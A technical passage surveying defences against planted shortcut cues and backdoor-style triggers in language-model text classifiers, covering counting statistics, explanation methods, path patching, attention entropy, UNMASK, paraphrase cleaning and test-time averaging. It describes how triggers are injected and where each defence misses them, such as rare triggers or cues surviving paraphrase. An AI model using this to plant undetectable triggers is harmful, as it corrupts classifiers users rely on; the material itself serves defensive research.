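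This share, p(y | x), ranks rare words too high, as does the entropy definition of a spurious token. Gardner and colleagues point out that pointwise mutual information (PMI), a common measure equal to the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y), gives the same ranking in balanced data.

Their z-statistic, which He and colleagues also use in their filter against backdoors, takes the number of occurrences into account. Suppose "thexxxx" appears in 4,000 of the 10,000 training reviews in the suffix benchmark, and 90% of those are negative. Its z is (0.9 − 0.5)/√(0.25/4,000), or about 51, which would put it at or near the top of the list. By comparison, a real opinion word that appears in 300 reviews, 85% positive, has a z of about 12, and a word that appears in three reviews, all negative, has a z of only 1.7.

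Such a list can be short enough for a person to read. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a test set of commonsense statements, reports an audit that flagged 83 of 3,852 words after excluding those that occurred fewer than 20 times. In a sentiment dataset, many of the flagged words would be genuine opinion words, which someone would have to cross off.

The count fails when the cue isn't a single repeated word. If every positive film review contains a random date from a 200-year range, most dates occur once or not at all, and a word that occurs once has a z of 1. To find the cue, the auditor would have to think of processing the dates before counting them. Splitting them at their hyphens would make each year occur in about 62 of the 12,500 positive reviews, and since a year such as 2078 hardly ever appears in a real review, its z would be about 8. Replacing every digit with the same symbol would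 turn all the dates into one string with a z of about 112.

Combinations of words are harder to find. One of the cues in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* is a pair of tokens whose order determines the label. Each token occurs equally often with both labels, so each has a z near zero. An auditor could count ordered pairs, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs, and with that many comparisons some will look strongly predictive by chance. A style such as formality is also hard to find because it is spread over many words, each of which may be only weakly related to the label.

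### Explanation methods with a known answer

A defender can also look for the cue in a trained model. Explanation methods score each word in a text by its influence on the prediction, and a word that scores high but has no bearing on the task may be the cue. These explanations are difficult to check on natural data because nobody knows which words the model used, but researchers can check them against a cue they planted themselves.

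*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tests the methods in this way on three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. It enlarges each dataset by 20% by copying random examples and adding a cue to each copy, made of tokens that occur nowhere else. The cue alone determines the copy's label, even when the text doesn't fit that label. The cue is either a single token, a token that counts only if another token is present, or an ordered pair of tokens.

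The trained models followed the cue in at least 99.7% of synthetic test examples, and their average accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 points. The cue tokens must therefore be the most important words in the synthetic examples, and a good explanation should rank them first. The paper compares four kinds of method:

- Gradient methods measure how quickly the model's output changes as a token's embedding changes. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token.) This gives a list of numbers for each token, which a further step has to reduce to one score.
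- Gradient times input takes the dot product of that list and the embedding.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between an uninformative input and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- LIME hides random sets of words, records the predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them.

The table shows precision, the share of cue tokens that a method ranked at the top, for all nine combinations of dataset and cue. Integrated gradients and LIME use their best settings.

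| Method | BERT, average | BERT, lowest | LSTM, average | LSTM, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, scored by length | 98% | 87% | 61% | 37% |
| Gradient, scored by the mean | 42% | 38% | 35% | 20% |
| Gradient times input | 44% | 29% | 82% | 35% |
| Integrated gradients | 65% | 47% | 88% | 67% |
| LIME | 83% | 59% | 85% | 66% |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in the last step. One takes the mean, which lets positive and negative numbers cancel, and the other takes the length (the square root of the sum of squares), which doesn't. The paper attributes another team's low success rate of 12–13% on single planted tokens to the use of means.

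A method that found simple cues did not always find harder ones. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token cue, but only 35% of the tokens in one of the two-token cues. It often ranked one token of a pair first and the other far lower. In the toxicity data, a reader would have had to look 13 to 26 places down the ranking, on average, to see both.

These results come from one training run per model, with cues that always matched the label. In the suffix benchmark, the cue is wrong 10% of the time, so the model also benefits from using the rest of the text, and it is less clear how the words should be ranked. Each explanation covers only one text, so a defender who doesn't know the cue would have to explain many predictions and look for words that repeatedly rank first.

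Explanations that highlight parts of an input can't reveal a cue that is missing from it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on pictures of sheep with a red square in the corner and pictures of cows without one. A heatmap of a misclassified test picture couldn't reveal the problem, because the test pictures had no square. The researchers then compared the test picture's gradient with those of the training pictures, and the most similar ones came from sheep with the square. The same difficulty could arise in text if dates appeared only in the positive training reviews. If the model then labeled a positive review negative because it had no date, no word in the review would explain the error, and the reason could be found only in the training examples.

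### Tracing the cue through the network

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used planted cues to study how a model processes a shortcut. For *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, they created ActorCorr, the film-review dataset with planted actors' names, and trained GPT-2 on it. When only 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews contained planted names, accuracy was 77% on reviews with their original names and an average of 33 points lower with a misleading name. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Because the reviews were cut to about two sentences, the names were probably more useful to the model than they would be in full reviews.

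To find the parts of the network responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching:

1. Run the model on a review that contains the planted name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length, and store the output of each part of the network.
3. Run the first review again, replacing one part's output with the stored version, and measure how much the difference between the two label scores changes.

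Most of the direct effect came from a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. These heads reacted to the actor's name, using information that earlier layers had retrieved about it, and pushed the prediction towards a label before the model had processed the whole input. To check this, Eshuijs and colleagues transferred the activity of these parts from reviews with the negative actor's name to reviews with random names. This reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones, so these parts explain much of the effect but not all of it.

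Path patching works only if the cue is already known, because someone has to replace it with a neutral name. The same paper also introduces a method that traces the decisions of such heads back to individual words, which can help detect a shortcut. Switching off the heads greatly reduced the effect of the names and barely changed the rest of the model's performance.

### Attention entropy

Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest a simpler sign, which is concentrated attention. If a model relies on a date, its attention should concentrate on that date. They measure concentration by the entropy of the attention shares, which is low when a few tokens get most of the attention. They propose investigating a dataset if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other. This test can be run without first identifying the cue.

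The evidence for the 95% threshold is thin. The published examples cover four models, all trained from the smallest language model in the study, and show one attention head's response to the same two film reviews.

| LoRA rank | Dates in the positive review | Entropy, positive review | Entropy, negative review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | 6.63 | 7.58 | 87% |
| 1 | 10% of its length | 6.90 | 7.60 | 91% |
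| 64 | one | 7.05 | 7.62 | 92% |
| 64 | 10% of its length | 7.21 | 7.65 | 94% |

The reviews also differ in length, which affects entropy. Attention spread evenly over n tokens has an entropy of log₂ n. The positive review has roughly 200 tokens when it contains one date, and the negative one has roughly 320, so even attention would give entropies of about 7.6 and 8.3. Their ratio of 92% is already below the threshold, although even attention gives the date no more weight than any other token.

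Length could therefore account for the whole difference in the third row of the table, though not in the first. A fairer test would use many reviews, divide each entropy by log₂ n, and include a model trained on clean data. Attention also may not reflect a word's influence on the prediction, since a model can attend to a word without using it.

### Letting a language model propose the cues

The main weakness of word counts is that someone has to decide what to count. *UNMASK* addresses this by having a language model read training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggest surface patterns that seem unnecessary for the task. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether it contains a date. Another language model checks the code, and the program merges near-duplicates.

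To screen the candidate patterns, the program then splits the examples into two parts. It runs Fisher's exact test on the first part to check whether each pattern occurs with a label more often than chance would explain, correcting for the number of patterns tested. Patterns that pass must pass again on the second part. Finally, the program applies the rewriting test described earlier, which removes a pattern from a text to see whether the classifier relies on it.

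That test confirmed most of the patterns in MultiNLI but none of the sentiment patterns, which were opinion words. Trying to remove BERT's reliance on those words anyway barely changed its accuracy on film reviews (92.07% before and 91.85% after).

The paper then uses the confirmed patterns in several protective training methods. On HANS, which tests whether word overlap misleads a model, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.41% to 64.99% and RoBERTa's by about four points, from 74.48%.

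The more informative comparison uses CivilComments, the toxicity dataset, in which mentions of certain social groups are known to correlate with the toxic label. The paper tries several ways of finding cues and applies the same remedy each time, retraining BERT's final layer on groups of equal size.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 58.97% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80% |
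| High-PMI words that pass *UNMASK*'s statistical tests | 68.19% |
| Language model's suggestions without statistical tests | 65.10% |
| *UNMASK* | 71.84% |
| Human labels, in an earlier study | 70.1% |

The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the eight social groups in the benchmark. *UNMASK*'s patterns covered six, missing only "male" and "female". However, whether *UNMASK*'s patterns work better than the PMI words depends on the remedy. With a product of experts, worst-group accuracy was 69.34% using the PMI words and 65.96% using *UNMASK*'s patterns.

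All these tests used natural cues, so how well *UNMASK* would find an injected one is uncertain. A language model should easily notice a suffix or a varied date and write it as a rule. But the program has an optional filter that discards any pattern found in too large a share of a class, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the label's definition. This filter could remove an injected cue, since the suffix "xxxx" is in 90% of the negative reviews in the suffix benchmark and an SSTI date can be in every text of its class.

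A rare trigger is hard to find because few examples contain it. The experiments used samples of 5,000 examples, in which a trigger that occurs in 0.1% of texts would appear about five times. The search also can't find styles, topics and other cues that depend on meaning, because exact rules can't describe them.

### Cleaning the text without knowing the cue

A defender could try to remove the cue without finding it by rewriting all the training text. Mateos Salles and colleagues tested this with short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They added a single token to the training reviews according to their label, had a language model paraphrase them, and fine-tuned DistilBERT on the result. The share of cues that survived depended on the type of token.

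| Paraphrasing model | Colours | Countries | Dates | Exclamation marks | HTML tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15.9% | 18.7% | 12.0% | 9.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 5.7% | 20.9% | 11.0% | 4.9% | 3.1% |

Tokens with a plausible meaning are harder to remove by paraphrasing because the paraphrase may include them as part of the text's meaning. When the word "Aquamarine" followed a complaint that a film was silly and tedious, the language model's paraphrase used it as the film's title. When "Argentina" was added to a remark about a biopic, the paraphrase described the film as being about Argentina.

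Paraphrasing reduced the rate of successful manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. The remaining 18.8% may be ordinary classification error, although Mateos Salles and colleagues interpret it as many attacks still working. DistilBERT misclassified about 20% of reviews when trained and tested on clean reviews, and about 24% when trained on clean paraphrases and tested on the originals. The success rate after paraphrasing also stayed between 17.9% and 21.5% for all five types of token, even though token survival ranged from 3% to 21%.

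If the figures are error rates, the token had almost complete control over the classifier without paraphrasing and almost none with it. Testing the paraphrase-trained model on the same reviews without the token would settle the question.

Names and numbers survived much more often in a second experiment. Llama 3 kept "Tokyo" in about 79% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model kept "Shakespeare" in 82%. The low survival rates for Google's Gemma models, as low as 2.8% for "$5", are misleading because those models often produced fragments instead of paraphrases. The choice of model may also partly explain the difference from the first experiment, which used the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. The second experiment appears to use the base version, which may be more likely to copy text.

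Mateos Salles and colleagues then tested eight settings in which more than 75% of the tokens survived paraphrasing. They took a quarter of the training data and added a token to 70% of it, using a different token for each label. They paraphrased the texts, fine-tuned DistilBERT on them with LoRA, and then added the opposite label's token to each test text. This changed between 62.4% and 85.2% of predictions, and in most settings accuracy fell to 3% or less.

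These success rates aren't comparable with the 18.8%, because they count every change in prediction and come from settings chosen for high survival. They do show why partial cleaning can fail. If 70% of the texts have a cue and about 76% of the cues survive, 53% of the texts still have one. The surviving cues still always appear with the same label, so paraphrasing lowers the prevalence but not the cue strength. Eshuijs and colleagues' results suggest that the prevalence may have to be very low before the problem goes away.

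Grammar correction left most of the names and numbers in place when Mateos Salles and colleagues tested it. They used two correction programs, one based on the language model T5, and a combination of both. Each program alone left 73% to 95% of the names and numbers, and the combination left 69% to 87%. Such tools are designed to preserve a writer's words, and a stray "Harvard" isn't necessarily a grammatical error. Neither experiment included a suffix such as "thexxxx", which looks like a typing mistake and would probably be easier to correct.

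Paraphrasing can also lower a classifier's accuracy when there is no cue to remove. Training on clean paraphrases and testing on original reviews lowered DistilBERT's accuracy from 79.7% to 76.1%. It lowered the accuracy of DialoGPT, a model designed for conversation, from 78.7% to 59.4%, but did not affect a third model, which has 335 million parameters.

### Averaging over edits at test time

A user who can't retrain a model can still correct its predictions. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, propose making a copy of each input for every value of the cue, running the model on all the copies, and averaging the results:

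f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) · M(x with cue s)

Here M is the model's probability for one of the labels, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. The original cue no longer matters, because every version of the text produces the same set of copies. But the method requires the defender to name the cue and list its possible values.

The choice of weights affects the probabilities. The text of the lukewarm review from earlier gives odds of 3 to 1 that it is positive. With suffixes at a strength of 90%, an ideal learner gives the review a 96.4% probability of being positive with the positive suffix and 25% with the negative one. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 61%, but the correct probability from the text alone is 75%.

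The ideal weight for each suffix is the probability, in the training data, that a review with this text has that suffix. For the lukewarm review, the positive suffix has a weight of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the negative suffix has a weight of 0.3. The weighted average is then 0.7 × 96.4% + 0.3 × 25% = 75%.

These weights depend on the training data, and a user generally can't work them out from the model's predictions and unlabelled test texts. The same two predictions, 96.4% and 25%, would also result if the text's own odds were 9 to 1 and the positive suffix occurred in 97.5% of positive reviews and 32.5% of negative ones. The correct answer would then be 90%, and the user couldn't tell from the predictions which answer is right. Knowing the share of positive labels in the training data would help, since under the paper's assumptions the corrected probabilities should average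 to that share.

Matton and colleagues offer two practical substitutes for the ideal weights. The first is equal weights. They prove that any fixed weights rank texts in the same order as the ideal ones, because changing the cue shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount. The probabilities themselves may still be wrong. The second is to weight each copy by the probability the language model assigns to its text. This gives the ideal weights if the model has learned the training distribution of texts as well as labels, and if the edits change only the cue.

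They tested both on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model classifies a solution to a maths problem as correct or incorrect, and the cue is a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, it classifies the subject of a biography as an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is gender. The cue strength was 95% in training, and the test reversed the correlation. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

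| Task and training | No correction | Equal weights | Weights from the model | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on text and label | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Maths, trained on label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, trained on text and label | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, trained on label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 |

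Both substitutes greatly improved the ranking. As the theory predicts, the model's own weights did better than the other substitute when training had covered the text as well as the label. They did worse when training had covered only the label. A procedure that chooses between the two substitutes without labelled data usually picked the better one. It checks how strongly the cue moves the predictions, whether one copy nearly always gets most of the weight, and whether the weights agree with the predictions.

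Averaging can't add task knowledge that a model never learned, which may be why balanced training did much better in the second row. The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. Their AUROC on the maths task rose from 0.113 to 0.609 with equal weights, so these models already tended to agree with a stated opinion.

The suffix benchmark would be an easy case, since a program can swap "xxxx" and "yyyy" perfectly. One-sided dates are harder because the theory requires each value of the cue to occur with both labels. If a model gives every dated review a 100% probability of being positive, the average probability across the dated and undated copies cannot fall below 50%, so averaging with equal weights would label practically every review positive. Deleting the date and using only the undated copy would be better, although the model may then lean towards "negative" because undated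 reviews were more often negative in training.
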